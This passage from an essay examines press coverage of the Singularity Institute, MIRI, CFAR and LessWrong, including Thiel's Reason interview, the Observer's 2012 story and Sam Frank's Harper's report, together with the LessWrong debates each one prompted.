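Four years before the profile, Thiel had explained his support for the Institute to Ronald Bailey of Reason. They had met at a party Thiel held for the 2007 Summit at his San Francisco townhouse, with perhaps a hundred guests from the technology world. Thiel does most of the talking in the interview, and four of Bailey's sixteen questions and remarks mention the Institute by name.

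Thiel defined the Singularity as the point at which change comes so fast that nobody can extrapolate from the past. Bailey suggested that the people at the Institute meant something narrower, the creation of an intelligence greater than ours. Thiel replied that there were many versions. He said computers, enhanced human beings, biotechnology or nanotechnology might bring it about, and it was very hard to know which trend would dominate. He thought the hopes for AI might have to wait centuries if Moore's Law failed and engineers could no longer double the number of transistors on a chip at regular intervals.

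Yudkowsky, who gave a talk at the same Summit that Bailey reported elsewhere, distinguished accelerating change from the intelligence explosion. But Bailey's introduction to the interview said that the Institute "takes it for granted" that exponentially accelerating information technology will produce superhuman minds. Readers of the interview therefore get a mixture of the two ideas from Bailey and an even looser one from Thiel, the donor.

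Bailey then asked whether Thiel was betting that a Singularity would happen. Thiel would not give a probability. He admitted that there was something "kind of unscientific" about the idea, because a Singularity could happen only once and nobody could run an experiment on it. But he said that nobody could have put a number on the chance of a communist revolution in the early twentieth century either, and that people would have done well to worry about one. The comparison is a good reason not to ignore a danger merely because it is hard to measure. It helps less in deciding which dangers to worry about, since people have also feared many revolutions that never came.

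He thought few people took the subject seriously because they couldn't imagine it. People talk about the weather every day, he reasoned, so they find it easy to imagine the climate changing, and perhaps easy to get hysterical about it, but with computers running the world there was "just no imagination at all". He took public indifference as a sign of a blind spot, though it would look much the same if people were indifferent because the idea was wrong.

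Thiel and Bailey also discussed Bill Joy, the former chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had argued in a famous article that people should give up artificial intelligence, biotechnology and nanotechnology because they were too dangerous. Thiel called this "not even wrong". He said that if virtuous people gave up these technologies, evil people would develop them, and he mentioned the Chinese military and Islamic terrorist groups. He thought only something like a totalitarian world state could stop everybody, and he had just told Bailey that the totalitarian disasters of the twentieth century had helped make him a libertarian. He wanted free countries to "hit the accelerator really hard", and complained that regulation and cultural disapproval were holding them back.

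Thiel's argument rests on the assumption that the danger depends on who builds the machine. On the Institute's view, well-meaning engineers in a free country could produce Bostrom's paperclip machine as easily as a hostile army could. If so, accelerating is risky unless the work on goals stays ahead of the work on capability. Like Thiel, the Institute did not expect everyone to give up AI, and it hoped a friendly one would be built first. Thiel also said that people would have to choose which technologies to foster and which to be "more careful about". Still, he wanted to go faster while funding an organisation whose main message was that the goals had to be right first, a conflict that neither he nor Bailey raised.

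When Bailey asked why he supported the Institute, Thiel called it "a group of really smart people working on an important problem". He did not say what the problem was. He said such work is short of money because its benefits are spread thinly over everyone while the costs fall on a few, so no business can profit from it. He did not mention Yudkowsky or Friendly AI. He came closest to mentioning Friendly AI when asked whether he hoped to benefit from the research himself, replying that making sure "the technology arc is positive rather than negative" was not a bad thing.

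Thiel's views on death were milder in this interview than the 2011 headlines suggest. He guessed he would live to between 100 and 120, and said that work on life extension might only benefit people one or two hundred years later. Leon Kass, who had chaired President Bush's Council on Bioethics, thought seventy years was enough. Thiel answered that the useful question was whether it would be good to cure a particular cancer, or to keep minds and bodies young for longer. He rejected the idea that death gives life its purpose, saying "I think the purpose of life is life," but he was wary of the word "transhumanist" because it suggested running away from being human.

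Judging by the money Thiel committed, Packer's title was probably right to emphasise death over the Institute. In 2006 Thiel pledged $3.5 million in matching funds to the Methuselah Foundation, which supports research against ageing. By Tiku's count, Thiel's foundation had given the Institute at least $1.1 million by the summer of 2012. The gap may have been smaller than these figures suggest, because the pledge depended on other donors and the $1.1 million is a minimum.

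Bailey's interview let Thiel set out his reasons at length, and readers can check each step. But nobody in the interview was in a position to correct him about the Institute. Packer could describe the Institute in his own words, and did it well, but he also had to cover the rest of Thiel's life and his fortune.

### The *Observer* and the New York rationalists

Tiku's "Faith, Hope, and Singularity" was on the cover of the *New York Observer* in July 2012. Its subtitle was about entering the Matrix with "New York's Futurist Set". The *Observer* was a weekly newspaper that often published gossip about the city's elites, and several LessWrong members judged the story by the standards of a gossip paper.

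Tiku gained access to the rationalists partly through a private party. A commenter complained that she had not told guests what she did for a living, but also said that the hosts had announced the party on a "semi-public list". The announcement makes the complaint harder to judge, because hosts who advertise a party beyond their friends can expect strangers, but guests cannot decide what to keep to themselves if they don't know they are talking to a journalist.

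Tiku wrote about the guests' habits and relationships as well as their ideas. Some of the rationalists were polyamorous, and at some gatherings people lay together in what they called cuddle piles. One commenter, who seems to have talked to her, said that she had been very interested in members' sex lives. She called Yudkowsky "messianic", gave his IQ as 143 and mentioned his public dating profile. The story also covered the Institute's finances. One admirer on LessWrong said that it accurately summarised much of what members were doing and hoped to do.

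A former member of the New York group confirmed the general picture without embarrassment, commenting that the members were silly people who did silly things for fun and did not much care about looking dignified in front of each other. A reporter at a conference would hardly have seen that side of them. But while some of the Institute's readers and supporters lived in New York, its research staff were in California. Tiku could learn at a party how Yudkowsky's readers spent their evenings, but she was much less likely to learn whether his argument about machines was sound or what the Institute's researchers did on a working day.

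### The argument on LessWrong

On 25 July 2012 a member posted the story on LessWrong and asked whether it was accurate and a good introduction for people who had never heard of the site. The member was disappointed in the story and did not recognise the Toronto and Waterloo groups in it. In the discussion, which ran to 155 comments, another member said that the story did not fit London or Edinburgh either, but was close to how a tabloid would describe Berkeley, and that the groups in Berkeley and New York were "massively different in kind" from those almost anywhere else.

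Both could be right. Tiku's subtitle limited her story to New York, so she can hardly be blamed for leaving out Waterloo. But a reader who had never heard of LessWrong could not have known that the meetups differed so much, and would naturally have assumed that the party was typical of the whole movement.

Yudkowsky removed the link to the story from the post. He called the story tabloid reporting and said the site's policy was not to reward "trolling", by reporters or anyone else, with publicity or a better position in Google's results. Search engines rank a page partly by counting the links to it, so a link from a busy site like LessWrong would have helped the story rank higher. He said the member could put the link back and he would not remove it again, but he politely asked that it stay out. The member restored it with the "nofollow" attribute, which asks search engines not to count a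 link but still lets readers click on it.

This satisfied some people, but others had already objected to the removal, and their objections drew many votes. One commenter had looked for the story after a newcomer, who had joined LessWrong because of Tiku's article, mentioned it in the site's welcome thread. The commenter had then posted its address in another discussion. This commenter asked where the policy was written down and could find only an old essay by Yudkowsky about the first time a reporter wrote about him. Yudkowsky had assumed that a hatchet job required malice, but discovered that a reporter might write one just because it was a cliché and an easy way to fill a few column inches.

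Members were used to thinking about search results. Several wrote "phyg" instead of "cult", moving each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so that searches for "cult" would not turn up what they had written. This was a reasonable precaution for a small group worried about its reputation, although it might well have made an outsider who noticed it more suspicious.

They disagreed about whether the story was hostile. One called it "exceptionally nice for a hit piece on us by a gossip rag" and advised everyone to let it go. Another reasoned that the press has only a few categories for groups like theirs, and that being filed under "risqué" instead of "nutjob" was a victory. A third thought that Tiku had taken them seriously and that the *Observer* deserved all the traffic they could send it, and someone promptly replied that this was socially tone-deaf. A fourth defended the story because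 almost nothing in it was false, and considered that a remarkable achievement for a writer of light features.

If that was so, the case against the story had to rest on selection and tone. One member made that case, objecting to writers who mock "purely through framing and quotations", which is a serious objection to any feature. Others distrusted reporters altogether. A member whom a serious newspaper had covered three times said that most of what it printed was wrong or invented. Another argued that reporters get their power from readers who do not understand how badly reporters distort things. But a reader who had also been in the newspapers, and who knew many of the people in Tiku's story, felt able to correct for the distortion and said that what remained made a visit to the American rationalists less appealing.

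The longest argument was about Yudkowsky's openness. He had mentioned his relationships in the author's notes to his Harry Potter story before the article came out. A donor complained that Tiku had covered most of the things he had to overlook to give the Institute money. He argued that the Institute presented itself as the charity that did the most good with each extra dollar, and that Yudkowsky was its public face. If Yudkowsky's private life put readers off, the Institute lost money that it believed could affect everyone's future, and got very little in return. Another critic thought that people who set themselves up as experts on ethics and reasoning should expect others to look closely at how they live.

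Yudkowsky's defenders replied that secrecy would be far more worrying. One wrote that a leader with something to hide would behave quite differently, and that scrutiny of Yudkowsky had turned up nothing incriminating. Some liked having a leader who did not tailor every remark to avoid offending useful people, and feared that he would write less if he had to do so. Another suggested that people call polyamory "evangelical" whenever someone is open about it and unashamed. The donor's argument was about how strangers would react, so defending Yudkowsky's character did not answer it. But neither side had figures for how many donors the Institute had lost or gained this way.

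One commenter thought everybody was arguing about the wrong part of the story. Tiku had reported that the Thiel Foundation had given at least $1.1 million, more than four times as much as the next largest donor, and that the Institute's 2010 tax return showed assets of $462,470. The commenter, who disliked the existence of billionaires, had wondered for years how a self-taught man had come to run such an organisation, and now had the answer: "He has a billionaire friend." The commenter proposed that realists should read "funded by" as "controlled by", and suggested that LessWrong might avoid party politics to keep Thiel happy.

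The figures show that the Institute depended heavily on Thiel's money, which gave it a reason not to offend him, but the commenter had no evidence that he controlled it. Thiel's remarks to Bailey suggest that he didn't. He and the Institute disagreed about what the Singularity was and whether speed was desirable, and the Institute did not adopt his view on either question while he was funding it.

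It is harder to learn what the money was for from coverage of a patron or a party. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) asked the Institute whether substantially more funding would let it do substantially more. The Institute replied that it had no immediate plans for more funding, though it was thinking of upgrading its living and working quarters. A separate idea of Vassar's did need money. The Institute was still trying to lay the "basic groundwork" for a project to build a Friendly AI. It said the project could cost several million dollars a year once the groundwork and the right team were in place, which is more than the minimum Tiku reported for the Thiel foundation's total donations.

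## Sam Frank's report for Harper's, January 2015

Sam Frank's reporting for Harper's Magazine also began at a conference, but it lasted nine months and took him to an office, a workshop, a mansion and a university dining hall. Frank was a senior editor of Triple Canopy, a New York arts magazine. He wrote the article, "Come With Us If You Want to Live," in the first person, and it is partly about how his opinions changed.

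| When | Where | Whom he met | How he came to be there |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | Global Future 2045 congress, Lincoln Center, New York | Michael Vassar, former president of the Singularity Institute | Attended the talks; Vassar approached him in the lobby |
| July 2013 | MIRI's office, Berkeley | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Flew out for an interview, which he recorded |
| The following Friday to Monday | CFAR workshop, Rose Garden Inn, Berkeley | CFAR's staff and participants, and Vassar again | Took part |
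| 4 January 2014 | "Day of the Idealist", a mansion in Atherton, Silicon Valley | Start-up founders and transhumanists | Saw the event on Facebook |
| February 2014 | Ethereum meetup, Manhattan | Jonathan Mohan, a volunteer | Joined an audience of forty or fifty |
| March 2014 | Harvard University | Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's inventor | Took a bus to Boston to see him after a talk |

### From Ethereum to Occupy Wall Street

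The article opens at the Ethereum meetup, which took place near the end of Frank's reporting. Ethereum, still under development in February 2014, is a system for running programs on many computers so that no company or government controls them. Mohan asks who has heard of a distributed autonomous organisation, and Frank half raises an arm, as if to scratch his head. Mohan means a program that sells a service, pays its costs out of the earnings and can therefore run indefinitely. A young man asks how much "Skynet risk" there is, as in the *Terminator* films. Mohan expects thousands of these programs to start buying each other up for profit. He suggests adding the line "If Skynet then exit" to the code, though he doubts the programs would ever lead to Skynet.

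Mohan's joke comes close to the problem MIRI works on. A program that pursues profit with nobody in charge resembles Bostrom's paperclip machine. Mohan's line would work only if someone could define Skynet precisely enough for a program to recognise it, and the program had no reason to delete the line. Frank explains the paperclip machine two pages later but does not connect it with Mohan's remark.

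Frank goes back to 1 October 2011 and Occupy Wall Street, the protest camp in Manhattan's Zuccotti Park. He describes himself as a democratic socialist and an introvert, fond of the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's idea that everyone is an intellectual, even if society does not let everyone act as one. He joined a march out of curiosity, and three hours later he was in handcuffs on the Brooklyn Bridge. He spent part of the night in a cell with some left-wing environmentalists and judged three quarters of their ideas to be "bullshit", but the rest was enough to bring him back to the park for weeks. For the first time in his adult life, it seemed to him that anyone could help work out how people might govern themselves, but then the police cleared the park.

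Some months later Frank found a student's notes on lectures that Peter Thiel was giving at Stanford. Thiel had written in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible, and he was now telling students that if they did not take charge of the future, nobody else would. Frank found this repellent but kept reading. He took up CrossFit, the student's exercise programme, and began to change his diet. He also tried LessWrong, which the student's page linked to, but gave up because it read "as if for aliens".

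This long lead-up introduces the article's subject, which is who gets to remake society. Abou Farman had asked a narrower question at the 2009 Summit, about who would choose a machine's values. Frank had already tried one answer to the broader question in a park where anyone could speak. He wanted a hope as large as Thiel's that did not depend on a few exceptional people.

### Vassar at Lincoln Center

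A rich Russian was paying for the Global Future 2045 congress, hoping to hasten "cybernetic immortality", and Ray Kurzweil was to give the main speech. After an hour of one talk, Frank went out for coffee. A man with a MetaMed Research name tag, Vassar, asked him without introducing himself if he hadn't found it disorganised. Vassar then talked about his heroes, Thiel and Elon Musk, the relative abilities of physicists and biologists, and how he would save the world. "My brain hurt," Frank writes, and he went home. He looked for Vassar the next morning because nobody had ever talked to him like that.

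Frank calls Vassar an "eschatologist" among "acolytes of eternal life". Eschatology is the branch of theology concerned with the end of the world, and the word suits what Vassar said next. He saw several countdowns running at different speeds. In one, postmodern ideas destroy civilisation from within. In another, modern industry ruins the environment or a nuclear war kills everyone. In a third, a civilisation that has learned to criticise itself builds an artificial intelligence it cannot control. Only the third was MIRI's subject, and a reader new to these ideas could not have distinguished it from the rest, which was Vassar's own theory.

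Vassar also said he was not sure his task was as hard as founding the Roman Empire or the Catholic Church, but he thought it was harder than ordinary large ambitions, "like making a billion dollars".

Vassar had stepped down from the Institute early in 2012 to found MetaMed with Jaan Tallinn, who had worked on Skype. The company had $500,000 from Thiel and a staff that included young rationalists from LessWrong. It researched customers' individual medical problems for fees ranging from $25,000 for a literature review to a few hundred thousand dollars for a personalised study. Vassar said it would save many lives but was "not really about medicine", because he wanted to prove to everyone else that reason works.

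Frank saw Vassar again a month later, at a party on the last night of the CFAR workshop. Vassar was advising an actuary from Florida to become a professional poker player, move on to tournaments of the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, and eventually open the first Costco in northern Europe. Vassar was also raising money and wanted to make Thiel regret not having invested more. He thought a hundred million dollars, or a billion, would get Thiel's attention, and he would have liked a valuation of pi billion. In June he had spoken of a billion dollars as something other people wanted. He may have seen no conflict, if the money was only another way to prove his point, but a reporter who had met him once would have heard only one of these attitudes toward money.

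### An interview at MIRI

Frank came to his interview with Yudkowsky "costumed", as he puts it, in a T-shirt from a number-theory camp he had attended at fifteen. The front of the shirt summarized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Yudkowsky arrived late and asked whether the shirt accurately reflected Frank's abilities, so that he could "start blabbing math" at him. Eight minutes of probability and game theory followed.

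Frank prints none of the eight minutes of game theory. He reports that Yudkowsky kept grimacing "as if not quite in control of his face" while thinking, without telling readers what he was thinking about. He then explains the intelligence explosion and Friendly AI clearly in his own words, but leaves out what MIRI's researchers were doing about them that summer. Most readers could not have followed all eight minutes, but they might have followed an outline of one problem, and Frank was better prepared than most reporters to write one.

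The details about Yudkowsky's past come from papers and an autobiography he posted online when he was young. In the autobiography, which he later removed, he described a breakdown at eleven and a half, after which he could not make himself do things. He studied his own mind to get around its habits, and believed he could bring the Singularity forward by twenty years.

A college student then walked in and asked Yudkowsky to sign a copy of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* with the words "I am who I am". "Alrighty," said Yudkowsky, and signed. God answers Moses with nearly the same words in the Book of Exodus, though Frank doesn't point this out. The scene is good evidence that Yudkowsky had young admirers who felt free to interrupt him at work. But the student chose the words, perhaps as a joke, so they reveal little about how Yudkowsky saw himself. Someone retelling the story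 from memory could easily leave out the student and say that Yudkowsky signs his books as God.

Yudkowsky asked whether Frank had read the story, and guessed that he had not. Frank had read some of it and hated it. Yudkowsky warned him that some people read it for sixty hours straight. On the way out, he suggested that Frank turn the recorder back on for a final thought. He said that he and his colleagues were continuing the work of the Enlightenment. He had evidently thought about how the interview should end, and Frank ended the scene with those words.

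To gauge how many readers the story had drawn to LessWrong, Yudkowsky's website, Frank used a 2013 survey of the site's readers. A quarter of the 1,636 respondents had found the site through the story. When asked which catastrophe was most likely to kill at least 90 percent of humanity by 2100, respondents ranked an engineered pandemic first, environmental collapse second and unfriendly AI only third.

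Frank is less even-handed with their politics. Forty respondents, about 2.4 per cent, called themselves reactionaries, and Frank gives them a long, funny sentence about monarchists, pickup artists and people who would like an all-powerful alien named Fnargl to rule the world. Forty-two others were futarchists, who want betting markets to choose policies, as Robin Hanson proposed. Frank gives no figures for liberals, socialists or libertarians, though all were common answers. He also quotes a respondent who wanted autocracy with "myself as autocrat", and calls such answers "suggestive statistical irrelevancies". He thus concedes that they prove nothing, but they still affect readers' impression of the group.

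### The workshop weekend

The workshop started the day after the interview, in a hotel decorated in red, green and brocade. Most participants were in their twenties, and men outnumbered women by about three to one. The group included mathematicians, software engineers, employees of Google and Facebook, a scientist who studied soot, a Mormon who had become an atheist, an atheist who had become a Catholic, and an eighteen-year-old whom Thiel's foundation had paid $100,000 to leave college and start a company.

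On Friday night Frank talked to Benja, a German graduate student he had noticed at MIRI the day before. Benja had come to the workshop to stop procrastinating. He had thought death was terrible since he was small, and he hoped to pay to have his ageing parents' bodies frozen. He admitted that the danger from AI sounded like "crazy talk" to part of his brain, but he found the probabilities persuasive. He put the chance of another century without an intelligence explosion at only about 30 per cent.

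Readers can learn more about belief in the group from this short conversation than from most reporting from the Summits. Benja held an estimate that also felt absurd to him, and he said so to someone who was about to spend four days in the same hotel.

Classes ran about six hours a day, and conversation went on well into the night. Julia Galef told the participants that they were running rationality on "human hardware". They could become a little more aware of their own reasoning and a little better at adjusting beliefs to evidence, but not perfectly rational. The sessions covered habits, motivation and leaving tasks to one's future self, with frequent references to Daniel Kahneman's research.

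Geoff Anders, who ran a separate Thiel-funded organisation called Leverage Research, taught goal factoring, an exercise in which a person takes a goal and keeps asking what it is for until only things wanted for their own sake remain. The person can then look for better ways to get them. A complete map would take many tens of hours. Anders had derived the method from his own theory of psychology. Leverage's published plan for the world had nearly 300 steps. An early step was to find a good philosophical method, and the last was "Done." Anders left early on Saturday to supervise an experiment in which members of his staff slept for three hours a night and took three twenty-minute naps a day. He kept such a schedule himself and worked 105 hours a week.

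Frank describes all this without argument, and the accumulated detail is comic. It also blurs the distinction between Anders's views and CFAR's. Anders was a visiting teacher with his own theory and staff, but he gets more space than Galef, who was CFAR's president. Frank mentions that goal factoring came from Anders's theory but doesn't discuss whether CFAR accepted the theory or only the exercise. He also doesn't say whether he tried the exercise on his own goals, although he was there as a participant.

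Over the weekend, Frank found "joy in meeting peers after years of isolation" and a real interest in new ideas, especially ones that people could test. He also found the group insular and "witheringly focused on productivity". Almost everyone disliked politics, which they thought was tribal and upsetting, and conversations soon returned to mathematics and philosophy. Frank considered this a serious failing because he had learned at Zuccotti Park that politics could belong to anyone.

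On Monday afternoon Andrew Critch, one of CFAR's founders, gave the closing speech. He asked the participants to remember when they had first wondered how their minds worked, and to think of all the people in history who had wondered the same and could do nothing about it. He was crying. He told them to be grateful for Kahneman and others like him, to carry the torch like explorers, and to keep in touch by email.

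Frank lets Critch talk at length, and the speech is moving if read as sincere, because Critch is upset on behalf of people who died without help. Frank also keeps every "like", so a reader could laugh at the last words. The notes that participants stuck on the walls support the sincere reading. One said, in part, "i am not alone", and the note below it was a LessWrong slogan about winning.

That night one of Frank's roommates, a Google scientist who worked on neural networks, gave him the opposite view. The scientist thought the others were the nicest people you could meet, but asked whether effective, rational people would be there at all: "Something a little weird, no?" Frank walks outside for air in the next sentence, so nobody answers. This placement makes the question seem stronger than it is. The scientist had come too, on a whim, and clever people take courses in things they are already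 good at. He was also one of the few people in the article who built AI systems for a living, and Frank had shared a room with him all weekend. If Frank asked him what he thought of MIRI's argument about machines, the article doesn't include his answer. It gives only Frank's word that AI specialists disagree.

### What Vassar's company did to the picture

Vassar gives the article's fullest account of the rationalists' purpose during a car ride late at night after the party. Frank wondered whether Vassar was drunk but accepted a lift back to the hotel, and on the way he asked him what the rationalists were going to save the world from.

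Vassar replied that only about one person in three thousand still had a set of skills that everyone was supposed to have. He said the culture would change almost completely between 2020 and 2035. Young people like those at Occupy, who had protested "with no goals", would inherit power simply because their elders would be too old, too bankrupt or too far behind the technology. It would help if they had learned to argue and reason by then, and his own people would have to lead the way.

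Vassar's figure of one in three thousand is very far from Gramsci's view. But Vassar was not simply elitist, since he expected power to pass to a whole generation and wanted that generation to be ready. In the article, he offers no evidence for the figure or the dates, and Frank does not ask for any.

Frank pressed Vassar "gently" about elitism. Vassar took the objection to be about appearances, and regretted that only people most others find unappealing had kept the heritage alive. Frank tells the reader that he had meant "rationalism as itself a failure of the imagination". This is his most serious criticism of the group, and by Frank's account, Vassar never understood it. Neither Yudkowsky nor Galef gets a chance to answer it in the article. Galef might have pointed out that CFAR had spent the whole weekend trying to teach the skills Vassar thought so rare.

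Vassar was no longer an officer of MIRI when Frank met him, and he ran neither of the organisations that Frank visited. In the article, he introduces Frank to the subject, returns at the party, explains the movement and makes the prediction that Frank later uses to turn to the future of capitalism. MIRI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, does not appear. Anna Salamon, who ran CFAR, appears once, in a hallway, arguing with Vassar about whether people pursue pleasure or something more general. Frank interviews Yudkowsky once. Frank's reliance on Vassar is understandable, because Vassar was the best talker he met and spoke to him more freely than anyone else did. But a reader would come away thinking that the rationalists as a group held Vassar's theory of history.

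Frank's months of reporting partly make up for this. They let him show, for example, how many of the people he happened to meet had some connection with Thiel. Thiel's money had gone to MetaMed, to Leverage and to the eighteen-year-old at the workshop. An employee of Thiel's investment firm was at the mansion in January, and Buterin received one of Thiel's fellowships a few months later. Frank does not show Thiel telling any of them what to think.

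Frank's own attitude also had time to change, as it would not have on a two-day visit. He hated the Harry Potter story at first, but back on the East Coast that autumn he tried it again and kept turning the pages, "hundreds then thousands of times", imagining how it would have appealed to him when he was much younger. He still called it an "unending, self-satisfied parable about rationality and transhumanism, with jokes".

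### The mansion and the alternative

The Day of the Idealist was billed as a day for a "handful" of high performers to set goals for the new year. Frank thought it was like the CFAR workshop "without the rigor", one of his more favorable remarks about CFAR. "Everyone was a capitalist; everyone was postpolitical," he writes. He argued with a man in a Tesla jacket who said that nobody had a right to housing and that programmers were the people who mattered.

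The ugliest scene in the article comes from this day, but Frank did not witness it. His friend Courtney told him that someone in a discussion had suggested employers hire prostitutes for mathematicians, so that they wouldn't waste time in bars. When she objected that some mathematicians might be women, someone replied that the women could be the prostitutes. Frank does not identify the speakers or connect them with LessWrong or CFAR. But at least one LessWrong reader was in the house, and anyone who had just read thirty paragraphs about rationalists would probably assume the speakers were rationalists too.

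Frank also met Andrés Gómez Emilsson, a graduate student who headed Stanford's transhumanist association and wanted to minimise the world's suffering, including that of zebras, before maximising its pleasure. Emilsson thought that people might one day genetically engineer lions to be herbivores, or have drones drop them laboratory-grown meat. When Frank asked about hubris, Emilsson answered that food chains were less complex than quantum systems.

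Frank then describes, in a long paragraph, a near future in which robots take jobs, prices collapse, inequality grows "but cease[s] to matter" and companies run most of the world. He writes so fluently in the voice of Silicon Valley's investors that a hurried reader might take this for his own forecast. He then makes his main political accusation, that Thiel, Vassar and Yudkowsky "take it on faith" that corporate capitalism will bring abundance if left unchecked a little longer.

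Frank's evidence on Thiel is the Stanford lectures and the phrase "unthinking demos", Thiel's name for the voters who threaten progress. His evidence on Vassar is the conversation in the car, which was about old institutions failing, not about markets. He offers no evidence on Yudkowsky, who does not mention capitalism anywhere in the article. Frank's own explanation of Friendly AI says Yudkowsky expected technical progress to end in disaster unless someone solved a hard problem first.

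Frank offers Ethereum as an alternative. He imagines strangers paying into a coded contract that automatically sends money to any member who falls ill or loses a job, on terms they have all agreed to. If that worked, they might create a currency and divide it equally, then set up a voting system, and then admit more members. He wonders what the factions at Occupy could have done with such a tool, and whether it would have survived the infighting and the police.

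Frank contrasts the hope that a small number of gifted people will save everyone else with the hope that everyone will get a say through rules that nobody can secretly change. The comparison is not quite fair, because he judged the rationalists after a weekend with them in a hotel and Ethereum by what it might do once it existed.

Buterin, whom Frank met at Harvard, was also an imperfect representative of equality. He called himself a libertarian and a cautious anarcho-capitalist, someone who would like markets and voluntary agreements to replace the state. He had read Yudkowsky's Sequences and thought the Harry Potter story "a really good book". He was sympathetic to Occupy but thought it had lacked the infrastructure to reach its goals. He did not begrudge the rich their wealth, and cared more that everyone should have at least something. His ideal currency would give every person on earth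 one unit a year.

Frank told Buterin that it seemed naïve to expect mathematics and markets to solve the problem of politics. Buterin agreed, but said it was even more naïve to trust corruptible people and opaque institutions. Here, unlike in the exchange in the car, Frank tells the person concerned what he thinks and prints the answer.

Frank questioned the hope harder after finishing the article. In *Decentralized Autonomous Society*, the transcript of a public conversation in New York in December 2014, he and Buterin discussed whether voluntary insurance would amount to privatising Social Security. Frank pointed out that some people would join schemes that bankrupted them. Buterin said the same objection applied to any system that gave people power, since they might do something stupid. Buterin also acknowledged difficulties with a basic income. The software would have to determine whether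 two accounts belonged to two people or to one, and new currency might not be worth enough to live on, in which case "traditional government programs" would have to help.

Frank had opened that conversation by reading out Buterin's description of an ordinary day in the future. In it, the lock on a flat stops accepting the tenant's phone when the rent payments stop, and a car company makes its decisions partly by futarchy. Frank had listed futarchy, with some amusement, among the minority creeds on LessWrong. The people on the two sides in his report had read the same books and in some cases taken money from the same man, so it is harder to treat them as opposites.

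The article ends outside the dining hall, where Frank asks Buterin to pose for a photograph. Buterin, remarking that they are on the subject of Skynet, puts on mirrored sunglasses and sets his jaw like the Terminator. Frank had just argued that the Terminator films are about people acting together in a world where they cannot simply smash the machines.

### The headline

The article's title adapts a line from *The Terminator*. Its subtitle was "Among the apocalyptic libertarians of Silicon Valley", and the cover line of Harper's Magazine was "Power and Paranoia in Silicon Valley". Frank wrote on LessWrong that the headlines were not his, but he accepted that readers would see them first and judge him partly by them.

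The words "apocalyptic libertarians" in the subtitle changed the article's meaning. Frank calls Thiel and Buterin libertarians but never Yudkowsky or Vassar, and several LessWrong members protested that libertarians were a minority among them. The word "apocalyptic" does not appear in the text, although "eschatologist", which is close in meaning, does. Buterin, the libertarian Frank treats most sympathetically, thought Skynet was "a fun joke".

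Frank also said that he considered LessWrong, MIRI and CFAR an ignored or misunderstood part of Bay Area culture, not typical of Silicon Valley. He had gone to a technology conference to report on normal start-up culture, but that material was cut in editing. Without it, the article led one LessWrong reader to think Frank's thesis was that the rationalists were typical of the Valley, which the subheading suggests.

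*Decentralized Autonomous Society* (2014), the Swiss Institute's notice for Frank's conversation with Buterin, described the forthcoming article as being about "unfriendly artificial intelligence, rationalism, Harry Potter fan fiction, and crypto-anarchism". An editor might have presented the piece this way instead. The description is less exciting, but the article covers all four topics.

### The discussion on LessWrong

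Gwern, a prolific pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, posted long excerpts from Frank's report there on 12 December 2014. *New paper from MIRI* (2014), a LessWrong page announcing the Institute's work on decision theory, lists the post with 76 points and 154 comments.

One commenter thought some of the personal details came close to "character assassination", and imagined a reporter describing Alan Turing in the same style. Another added Turing's high-pitched stammer, yellow teeth and dirty fingernails. A third, who had read the full piece, found it "more affectionate than offensive" and suspected that the excerpts made it look worse. But someone who had read only the excerpts also found it affectionate.

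The details seem to have been accurate. A commenter who watched a video of one of Vassar's talks confirmed that his jackets were slightly too large. Another had seen Yudkowsky's face move the same way as he searched for a word in an online debate. Frank didn't reserve such descriptions for people he disagreed with. He liked Buterin, and described him as having jug ears, an "expanse of acned forehead" and a shoe that was falling apart.

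Still, accurate details can do harm. One member feared that readers of *Harper's* would remember only "something about a guy who can't control his face" the next time they heard of MIRI, and would not bother with its arguments. Frank may have included the twitches and grimaces because they contrast with his subjects' wish to master their own minds, or simply because he saw them. The same member complained that the Google scientist's question worked as "the voice of god", telling readers what to conclude. Gwern thought the article could have been much worse. Frank mentioned Roko's basilisk, a notorious thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who did not help to create it, but he did not explain it or spend half the article on it.

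Several people admired the writing. One called it the best article yet about the subculture, and a fan of the Harry Potter story called Frank's summary of it the best ever. Another suggested reading the piece as a travelogue, with short sentences and sudden leaps that convey the dizziness of a visitor who meets too many people too quickly. This reading fits the article better than the complaint that it failed to explain MIRI, but it is little comfort to MIRI, since the article was its main exposure that year to readers of a literary magazine.

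Frank joined the discussion. He expected the article to put some readers off and lead others to explore further, until the weird seemed more normal. This had happened to him, "but it took months of exposure". His readers, however, met the beanbags, the naps, the zebras and the alien within about half an hour, and one commenter was surprised at the sheer density of weirdness.

Frank added that he still struggled with how universalism and elitism coexisted in the community. A member answered that it was not contradictory to believe that a few people have found the way and that everyone should follow, since missionary religions and much philosophy believe the same. That answers a charge of inconsistency, but Frank's objection was closer to the opposite, that the position was consistent and gave most people nothing to do except follow.

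Frank also joked that he might be a neoreactionary by the next year. One commenter took this seriously and warned him against it, and Frank had to explain that he was joking.

The most productive misunderstanding was over Frank's description of CFAR as "overhygienic". Galef protested that CFAR only encouraged people to use hand sanitiser, which she thought sensible when forty people were sharing food for four days. Other members debated the merits of soap, American attitudes to germs and the risk of death from old leftovers, which one of them put at ten in a million. Frank had meant epistemic hygiene, the rationalists' own term for habits that keep unreliable beliefs from spreading. Galef replied that she might be indignant about that too, but would need to know what he objected to. If the president of CFAR could not tell what he meant, few *Harper's* subscribers can have understood it. The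 criticism was potentially more interesting than the remarks about clothes, because a group can be so careful about what it believes that it stops listening to outsiders, but Frank did not develop it in the article beyond that one word.

Some members wondered why anyone had talked to him. One argued that news organisations earn money by the page view, so they want a story more than the truth. Another replied that *Harper's* relies on subscriptions. A MIRI supporter thought the article was a mild loss, because MIRI needed to persuade computer scientists and a literary magazine could at best distract them. Others pointed out that refusing to talk would not have prevented an article, since a reporter could quote whatever was already online. One said that the worst piece ever to quote them was by a journalist who had never contacted them.

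The article supports the people who had talked to Frank. He met Vassar by accident, at a congress that neither MIRI nor CFAR had organised, and Vassar didn't need anyone's permission to speak to him. If both organisations had turned Frank away, he would still have had Vassar, but not Yudkowsky's interview, Benja's doubts, Galef's class or Critch's speech.

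## The New York Times Magazine and the CFAR workshop, 2016

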